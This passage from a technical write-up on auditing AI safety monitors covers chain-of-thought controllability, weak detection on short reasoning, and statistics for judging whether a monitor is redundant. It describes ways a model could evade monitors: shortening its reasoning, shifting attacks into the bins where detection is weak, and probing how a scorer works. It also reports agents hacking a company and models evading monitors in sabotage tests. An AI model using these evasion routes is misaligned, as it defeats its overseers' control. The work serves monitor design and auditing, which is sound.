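A model can therefore probably change baselines computed on its outputs more easily than baselines computed on its reasoning. The hallucination experiment by Janiak and colleagues also suggests that output length is easy to change, since asking for detailed answers was enough to make right and wrong answers almost equally long. An audit that stratifies by output length should assume that the model can choose which length bin its output falls into. The same assumption about reasoning length was harder to defend for the models of 2025.

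Such tests measure what a model does on request. A scheming policy would have to make the change without being asked, and might do so more or less reliably than it follows a user's unusual instruction. Nishimura-Gasparian points out that a model may be able to control its reasoning even when no prompt brings that ability out.

### How far the findings hold for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that overturns part of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on the question-answering part of CoT-Control for chains of between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

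| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI compares the models on chains of thought of similar length because longer chains are harder to control, so a model that writes less would otherwise look more controllable than it is. Stratifying an audit by length is the same precaution.

The increase appears in all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction that OpenAI reports. In one example, each model had to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. Astra described a quiet room and still answered correctly, but the two older models kept discussing the question. An auditor who uses the topic of the reasoning as a baseline feature can no longer assume that the topic stays fixed, at least on tasks easy enough to do without written reasoning.

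Astra's 60.9% is close to the 57.3% that the older open-weight models reached in their visible responses. The comparison is rough because the two suites use different constraints. Still, reasoning features used to be harder for models to change than output features, and that difference may be mostly gone for Astra.

The finding about training doesn't hold for Astra either. OpenAI reports that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and that the cause is still under investigation. Controllability also hasn't changed steadily from model to model. Nishimura-Gasparian lists 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.5 scored 1.7% in the length band above. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give good reason to test each new model instead of extrapolating from the last one.

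OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the evidence of reduced monitorability comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. That is relevant to how often attacks happen, but an audit for movement assumes that the model does attack, so the model's ability matters more than its inclination.

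### Detection when the reasoning is short

Shorter reasoning helps the adversary only if the monitor is weaker on it. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, introduced a suite of tests for this, in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning and answers a question about what the model did. In some tests, the prompt includes a hint, and the monitor judges whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor identifies which steps the model took to solve a problem, or judges whether its output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task.

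The suite summarises the results with a measure called g-mean². As Van Deventer and colleagues define it, the g-mean is the geometric mean of the detection rate $d$ and the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly lets through, which is one minus the false-positive rate $f$. Its square is therefore

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = d\,(1-f)$$

A monitor that catches 80% of attacks and flags 10% of benign outputs scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because $1-f$ is 0. One that flags outputs at random scores at most 0.25, when it flags half of them. The measure uses the monitor's actual decisions, so it can differ between bins even when their AUROCs are equal.

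According to OpenAI, Guan and colleagues found that monitorability generally improves as models write longer reasoning, and Astra's results show the same pattern. Monitors that read the reasoning are therefore usually weakest in the short bin, whereas the older Gemini probes failed on long inputs. Monitors that read the reasoning also do substantially better than those that see only actions and final outputs.

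This relation comes from recorded cases, so it does not show whether there is also an effect within bins. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol provides a partial answer, because Astra tends to write less at the same effort setting and is harder to monitor from its reasoning.

OpenAI attributes most of this difference to Astra's shorter chains, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. In three of the tests, the difference largely disappears among longer chains of matched length. This resembles a mix effect, because the monitor does about as well on both models' longer chains but Astra produces fewer of them. In two other tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that include a patient's opinion, Astra remains harder to monitor even at longer matched lengths, so some of the difference is a within-bin effect. An auditor who reweighted Sol's results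 to Astra's lengths would have predicted much of the decline but missed the difference that remains at matched lengths in these two tests.

This is a difference between two models, neither of which was choosing among bins. There is also some direct evidence that a model can change a baseline feature in response to monitoring. In one evaluation, when OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model could shorten that reasoning disproportionately, and it occasionally escaped detection by monitors given only the reasoning. A test set collected without any mention of monitoring would not contain this change in the feature's distribution.

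### Achieving the aim with less reasoning

The success probability $s_b$ from the cost model seems to have risen for short reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models when it can't reason in writing. OpenAI also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. If an attack is hard enough to need written reasoning, a monitor should still be able to read that reasoning. How much the adversary gives up by moving to the short bin therefore probably depends on how difficult the attack is. For an easy attack, it may give up almost nothing, as an audit of the worst bin assumes. For a hard attack, it may give up so much that it stays in the bins where the monitor works well.

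An average over all recorded attacks is hard to interpret when the attacks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the attacks in a test set are easy and succeed 90% of the time with short reasoning, while the other half are hard and succeed 10% of the time. The average of 50% describes neither group, and an adversary that can choose its attacks would choose the easy ones. If the adversary can choose the difficulty, the attacks should be binned by difficulty as well as by reasoning length.

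Less reasoning doesn't hide a model's actions. On the same suite, monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, though some of the improvement came from quirks of the tests. Monitors that saw everything did worse on Astra. In another evaluation, OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out a hidden sabotage task alongside ordinary coding work. Astra evaded reasoning-only monitors substantially more often than Sol did, but it almost never evaded a monitor that was built for that evaluation and read the full record, including actions.

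A monitor of actions can therefore be redundant on the recorded attacks but valuable once the model writes down less of its reasoning, like monitor E in the case for fixed data.

### Knowing which bins are weak

Even partial knowledge of the weak bins would help an adversary. In the three-bin example, the detection rates are 10% (the short bin), 60% and 90%. Suppose that length doesn't affect whether an attack succeeds and that each bin's rate stays the same when attacks move into it. An adversary that knows nothing about the rates and picks a bin at random for each attack has 53% of its attacks caught. This falls to 42.5% if it picks the short bin half the time and one of the other two at random otherwise, and to 10% if it always picks the short bin.

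(The 53% is already well below the 78.5% on the recorded mix, so the recorded figure can be too high even if the adversary knows nothing about the monitor.)

There is little direct evidence of what models know about their monitors. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reconstructed the agents' motive as wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Trying to understand a scorer is different from knowing a monitor's detection rate in each bin, but it suggests that some agents will look for such information without being asked.

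Models also increasingly recognise tests. On a shared set of simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs that the model identified the task as a possible test in 9.6% of Astra's trajectories and 2.8% of Sol's. This complicates collecting attacks, because a model that does so may choose a different bin from the one it would choose in real use. However, recognising a test doesn't show that a model can identify where monitoring is weak.

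A model may not need that knowledge if a rule of thumb happens to move its attacks to where the monitor is weak. For example, a model that writes less when a monitor is present moves its attacks towards short reasoning, where a monitor that reads reasoning is weak. The same habit would make attacks easier to catch if the monitor were weak on long texts instead. An auditor who finds that a model shortens its reasoning under monitoring should therefore check the detection rate on short reasoning first.

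## Designing an audit that allows for movement

The following procedure combines the sound parts of the four approaches. It is not an established standard, and the combination as a whole is untested.

1. List the baseline features and rate how easily the model can change each one.
2. Set the bins by what the model could produce, not by where the recorded attacks lie.
3. Fill thin and empty bins with constructed attacks, and confirm that they are attacks.
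4. Fix the threshold that the team will use, and report detection and false positives in every bin.
5. Report results for the recorded mix, the worst mix and the modelled best response.
6. Call a monitor redundant only if removing it changes none of those three results by more than a margin set in advance.
7. Repeat the audit when the model or the monitor changes.

### Rating the features and setting the bins

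The ratings in step 1 determine where the auditor needs to spend money on constructing attacks. If users set a feature, such as the topic of a task, the model can choose which tasks to attack on but can't turn one kind of task into another, so reweighting the recorded attacks is a reasonable way to allow for movement. If the model sets the feature, as with output length, it can move attacks into a bin from other bins, and the auditor needs constructed attacks to measure how often the monitor catches them.

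Rating a feature doesn't require any attacks. The auditor can ask the model to do ordinary tasks at several lengths and count how often it meets the requested length and still completes the task. These ratings go out of date quickly, as the jump in control over written reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra showed.

The same test gives the range of lengths that the bins should cover, from the shortest to the longest output that lets the model complete its tasks. Dividing the recorded attacks into quartiles is easier, but it puts attacks in every bin, so the bins won't show which lengths have no recorded attacks.

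Each extra bin needs its own data, and crossing four length bins with five topics makes 20 bins. Only features that the adversary can vary together are therefore worth crossing.

### How many attacks each bin needs

If a monitor misses a share $m$ of the attacks in a bin, it catches all of $n$ independent attacks with probability $(1-m)^n$. For $m = 0.05$ and $n = 59$ this is 4.8%. So if the monitor catches all 59 attacks in a bin, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate there is below 5%.

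That confidence applies to one bin. If a monitor had a miss rate of exactly 5% in each of 20 bins, the chance that at least one bin would pass wrongly could be as high as 64%. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the bins, so with $B$ bins the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/B)}{\ln(0.95)}$$

attacks in each bin, all caught. With 20 bins this is 117.

| Bins | Attacks per bin if none gets through | Attacks per bin if one gets through | Total if none gets through |
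|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 93 | 59 |
| 5 | 90 | 130 | 450 |
| 20 | 117 | 161 | 2,340 |

A team that can't run 2,340 attacks can merge bins or make a weaker claim. For example, showing that the miss rate is below 10% in each of 20 bins takes 57 attacks per bin, or 1,140 in total.

Working attacks may be scarce. When Debsarkar and Nahata kept one attempted backdoor per problem from Claude Sonnet 5, only 14 of 623 worked. At that rate, getting 117 working attacks would take about 5,200 attempts. They collected 99 by allowing up to 13 tries per problem, but later label checks removed 40 of the 99. They say they could have avoided this loss by running the checks while generating the attacks. The auditor should also count the failures in each bin, because these counts are needed to calculate the success rates that the best response depends on.

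The Bonferroni correction is too conservative when bins overlap, and fixed bins have arbitrary edges. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use a bootstrap to bound performance in many overlapping groups at once. In one example on synthetic data, they audited a method that produces a range of values that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They bounded how often the range contained the true value on 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input scale, and found with 95% confidence that the rate was at least 80.2% on every interval of length 1.

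An auditor could do this for output length, and would then be less likely to miss a weak stretch that straddles two bins. The auditor would still need attacks in thin bins. The first version of the method gave useless bounds for small groups, and the improved version makes them usable only by loosening the bounds for the largest groups.

### Why the lowest observed rate is too low

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attacks in every one of 20 bins, and the auditor tests 50 attacks in each. The lowest of the 20 observed rates will average about 69% by chance alone, so an auditor who reports it as the worst-bin rate will understate the true rate by about 11 points on average.

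The bias grows as the bins get finer. If the auditor cuts the same 1,000 attacks into five bins of 200, the lowest rate among the bins averages about 77%. Someone comparing two audits of the same monitor, one binned by topic and one by length, could conclude that topic matters more just because it had more bins.

Resampling the data doesn't automatically fix this. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 100 groups of 50 cases, all with a true rate of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 runs, none of the usual 95% bootstrap intervals for that variance contained zero, because each resample adds noise to rates that are already noisy. After they corrected for both sources of noise, the intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time. Their correction is for the variance, so an auditor can't apply it to the lowest rate.

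A simpler way to correct the lowest rate is to split the attacks in each bin randomly into two halves. The auditor finds the worst bin using one half and estimates its detection rate using the other. Bad luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the estimate in the example averages 80%. The estimate is less precise because it uses only half of the bin's attacks. If the monitor catches 20 of the 25 attacks in the second half, the 95% interval runs from 61% to 91%, compared with 67% to 89% for 40 out of 50.

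Splitting gives an unbiased estimate for the bin that the auditor picked, which may not be the worst bin. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these two targets for experiments in which a company picks the treatment that looks best. They show that an estimate's bias for the picked treatment and its bias for the truly best treatment differ by exactly the regret, which is the gap between the two treatments' true values. The same holds for a worst bin, with the signs reversed.

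The gap can be large. If one bin in the example instead has a true rate of 60% and the other 19 stay at 80%, an auditor with 25 attacks per bin in the first half picks the weak bin only about 64% of the time, and the split estimate averages about 67%. The plain minimum over all 50 attacks averages just under 60%, so the uncorrected figure is better here. In simulations, Berman and colleagues also found that the uncorrected estimate did best when treatments differed a lot. Cross-fitting, which swaps the roles of the two halves and averages the results, did best when treatments were similar.

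An auditor doesn't know in advance which case applies, and so should report the split estimate together with a lower limit that holds for all bins at once. The lowest of the Bonferroni-corrected limits is a valid lower limit for the true worst bin, whichever bin that is. But it is very cautious, and is a little under 50% when every bin has 50 attacks and a true rate of 80%.

Corrected limits are less trustworthy as evidence that a particular bin is weak. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a contest in which one candidate was truly better and put Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals around whichever candidate looked best. The intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. In an audit, a bin wrongly picked as worst has had bad luck, so its interval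 tends to lie too low. The lower limit remains safe, but the upper limit may make an ordinary bin look proven weak. Before a team builds a monitor for the apparent worst bin, it should check that bin on attacks that weren't used to choose it.

### One threshold or one for each bin

The auditor should fix the threshold using benign outputs from the monitored model before looking at any attack scores. The choice of benign outputs can change the measured gap in detection between models. Debsarkar and Nahata found a 17-point gap between the older models' backdoors and Sonnet 5's when they set the threshold on programs written by people. When they set it on Sonnet 5's own honest programs, the monitor caught 83% of the older models' backdoors and 74% of Sonnet 5's, a gap of 9 points.

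Setting a false-positive rate for each bin requires many benign outputs. A threshold at the second-highest of 99 benign scores is meant to flag 2% of benign outputs, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.5%. With 1,000 benign outputs in a bin and a threshold at the tenth-highest score, the range narrows to about 0.5% to 1.7%. Most of these outputs can easily be collected from ordinary use of the model, although the auditor may have to request benign outputs at unusual lengths.

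The team could instead set a separate threshold for each bin. In the earlier example, where the AUROC was 0.90 in both bins, this removed the adversary's reason to move. But separate thresholds equalise the false positive rate, and they equalise the detection rate only if the monitor separates attacks from benign outputs equally well in every bin. Suppose scores are normally distributed with equal variances, and the AUROC is 0.75 in the short bin and 0.95 in the long bin. If the team flags 1% of benign outputs in each bin, the monitor catches 50% of long attacks and 8.5% of short ones.

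The team could allow more false positives in the short bin and fewer in the long bin until the monitor catches the same share of attacks in both. If the bins hold the same number of benign outputs and the overall false-positive rate stays at 1%, that share is about 13%. This is an improvement if the adversary can move freely, because it would otherwise choose the short bin, where the monitor caught 8.5% of attacks. If short attacks rarely succeed, the team loses most of its detection of long attacks for little benefit. Changing the thresholds also can't compensate for a monitor that has little information about short outputs.

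If the length bins have hard edges, setting a separate threshold for each bin also gives the adversary a new reason to change an output's length, since an output just short of an edge may face a much laxer threshold than one just past it. A threshold that varies smoothly with length avoids the jump. In either case, the audit should use exactly the rule that will run in deployment.

### Reporting three results

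The earlier calculations for the recorded mix, the worst mix and the best response each rest on a different assumption about the adversary. The auditor should report the best response with upper limits on the success rate in each bin.

Sample splitting does not protect the best response from another kind of error, which *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* illustrates with an example from treatment choice.

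The 2026 paper describes a linear model that predicts past outcomes almost perfectly, even on held-out data. Yet the treatment it recommends has no effect, because the recommendation falls in a range where the model is wrong. Recorded attacks can mislead an auditor in the same way. Neither half of the data contains the attacks that would move into the chosen bin, so the results from the two halves agree but are both wrong.

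The auditor should therefore build more attacks in the best-response bin and measure the detection rate there again. If the new rate makes another bin the best response, the auditor repeats the test in that bin. The process ends after at most one round per bin.

### A rule for calling a monitor redundant

In the three-bin example, suppose the team runs monitors C, D and F on top of the monitoring already in place. Together they catch 60% of short attacks, 80% of medium ones and 98% of long ones. The team sets a margin of five percentage points before the audit, then removes each monitor in turn. For simplicity, the worst mix is the worst bin, and removing a monitor leaves the false-positive rate unchanged.

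| | Detection on recorded mix | Detection in worst bin | Adversary's best undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.6% | 60% | 0.16 |
| Without C | 89.1% | 10% | 0.27 |
| Without D | 86.0% | 60% | 0.16 |
| Without F | 86.6% | 60% | 0.32 |

The team keeps all three because C matters for the worst bin and the best response, D only for the recorded mix, and F mainly for the best response. If the audit had reported just one of these results, the team would have discarded at least one of C, D and F.

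Removing a monitor also removes its false positives, so in a real audit the team should reset the remaining thresholds to restore the same overall false-positive rate before comparing detection rates. It should also remove only one monitor at a time and repeat the audit before removing another. If C had an exact copy, removing either one would change nothing, but removing both would cut detection of short attacks to 10%.

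The margin is useful only if the audit is large enough to detect a loss of that size. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops tests of whether a disparity between groups exceeds a tolerance set in advance. One of these tests certifies a violation only when a lower confidence limit for the disparity is above the tolerance. If the limit is below the tolerance, the test hasn't proved a violation, but it also hasn't shown that the disparity is acceptable.

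A redundancy audit has to put the burden of proof on the claim that the monitor is unnecessary, so the team may remove a monitor only if the upper confidence limit for the loss is below the margin. With 20 attacks in a bin, a team could find that removing the monitor loses no detections, but the true loss could still be 14 points.

It is sufficient to check that removing a monitor lowers detection by no more than five points in every bin. Detection then falls by no more than five points on any mix of bins and in the worst bin. The adversary's best undetected success also rises by no more than 0.05, because each bin's success probability is at most 1. The sample sizes above apply directly if we count attacks lost when the monitor is removed instead of attacks missed. If none of 117 attacks in each of 20 bins is lost, the monitor is redundant under all three results. D shows that the check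 isn't necessary in general, since a loss of eight points in the long bin is only 5.6 points on the recorded mix.

An auditor needs less proof to flag a bin as suspicious than to certify it. Cherian and Candès require all their bounds to hold at the same time when they certify groups, but when they flag groups for high false-positive rates, they only limit the expected share of wrong flags, to 10% in one example. They reason that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. An auditor can use the looser standard to decide which bins to test with more constructed attacks.

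### When the adversary learns during the test

A new model may be better at changing its features, and a new monitor may change which bin is the best response, so a change to either requires a new audit. Each audit should use new attacks, because a team that has tuned its monitor on the old ones can't learn much from them. Repeating audits also raises the chance of a wrong pass. If each of 12 independent audits has a 5% chance of passing a monitor that ought to fail, the chance that at least one passes it is 46%. Dividing the 5% across the 12 audits keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of attacks required for a single bin from 59 to 107.

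These calculations assume that the adversary doesn't change during an audit. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) analyzes the case where it does. A player tries strategies in practice games against an opponent that learns from them, then either picks one strategy for the next game or declines to pick. In an audit, a strategy would be a monitor at its threshold, and a win would be a caught attack. The player wants a strategy that wins with probability at least $q$, and accepts at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of picking one that has already fallen below $q$.

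The opponent can adapt once more after the last practice game. An opponent that never changes and one that changes right after that game produce the same record, so no amount of evidence can distinguish them. Lyu and Xu prove that if the stopping time depends only on results that the opponent also sees, a rule that keeps the probability of a wrong pick below $\varepsilon$ will also pick a good strategy with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The stopping time has to depend on something random that the opponent can't see. Making only the final choice random doesn't help.

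Their rule for a single strategy starts by drawing a secret number $U$ between 0 and 1. Let $Y_t$ be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let $\delta$ be an assumed margin above the target. After each game the rule updates a measure of evidence $K$, which has a cap $\kappa$, and adds whatever exceeds the cap to a running total $S$:

$$\tilde K_t = K_{t-1}\left(1 + \frac{\delta\,(Y_t - q)}{q(1-q)}\right), \qquad K_t = \min(\kappa, \tilde K_t), \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + \tilde K_t - K_t$$

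The player picks the strategy once $S_t$ reaches $U$. The cap is small enough that no single game adds more than $\varepsilon$ to the total, so an opponent that chooses one moment to adapt is unlikely to choose the one just before the pick.

This protection is expensive. If a strategy starts $\Delta$ above the target, the number of games needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon\,\Delta^2}$$

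The amount of testing needed scales with $1/\varepsilon$ if the opponent may change, but only with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ if it is known not to. Tightening $\varepsilon$ from 5% to 1% therefore multiplies the testing by 5 for an opponent that may change, compared with about 1.5 for one that is known not to. The advantage also has to last for the whole test, so if the opponent learns too fast, no amount of testing is enough.

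The formula gives a growth rate but not a usable sample size. For a target of 90%, a starting advantage of 1.25 points and $\varepsilon$ of 5%, Lyu and Xu's proven bounds put the number of games between 720 and about 410,000.

In the simulations with a 60% target, the rule, combined with a screening stage, picked a strategy that still met the target in 94.5% to 97.1% of runs. In the setting where the opponent adapted after a certain number of wins, a standard likelihood-ratio test did so in 53.3% of runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair because that test was set to detect a win rate of 65%, while the true rate was 62% for most of the run. In the two settings where the strategy declined gradually, the rule used more than 13,000 games on average, far more than a team could run if people had to check every attack.

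The guarantee assumes that once a strategy falls below the target, it stays at or below the target for as long as the player uses it. An adversary whose attacks moved back and forth between bins could break that assumption, and Lyu and Xu leave open how much the risk of a wrong pick would then rise. The guarantee also covers only the next game, while a team may rely on a monitor for months.

For most teams, it takes less work to stop the adversary from learning during the audit than to allow for it. They can freeze the model and the monitor, keep the results out of the model's training data and context, and hold back a final set of attacks to use once. The ordinary sample sizes then apply to that version of the model, but not to a later version that has learned from the results.

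### Features that nobody thought to bin

The audit can't reveal movement along a feature that isn't on the list. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attacks in every length bin, so the auditor finds no weak length. Within each bin, half the attacks are in a programming language where the monitor catches 95%, and the other half are in one where it catches 65%. An adversary that used only the second language would lower detection to 65% without changing the length of its attacks.

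More data won't help, because the rate in each length bin would just get closer to 80%. Lum and colleagues similarly point out that fairness measurements can't show whether the analyst chose the right groups. The worst-case method of Li and colleagues likewise gives a guarantee only for the attributes the auditor included.

An auditor can reduce this risk by looking for what missed attacks have in common. The auditor has to search one half of the data and confirm any pattern on the other half, because with hundreds of candidate features, some will match the misses by chance. It also helps if some of the people who write attacks haven't seen the list of bins, because their attacks are more likely to vary in ways the auditor didn't plan for. Neither method can find a feature that is the same in every attack the team has collected. If all the attacks were in one programming language, for example,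 the audit would provide no evidence about attacks in other languages.
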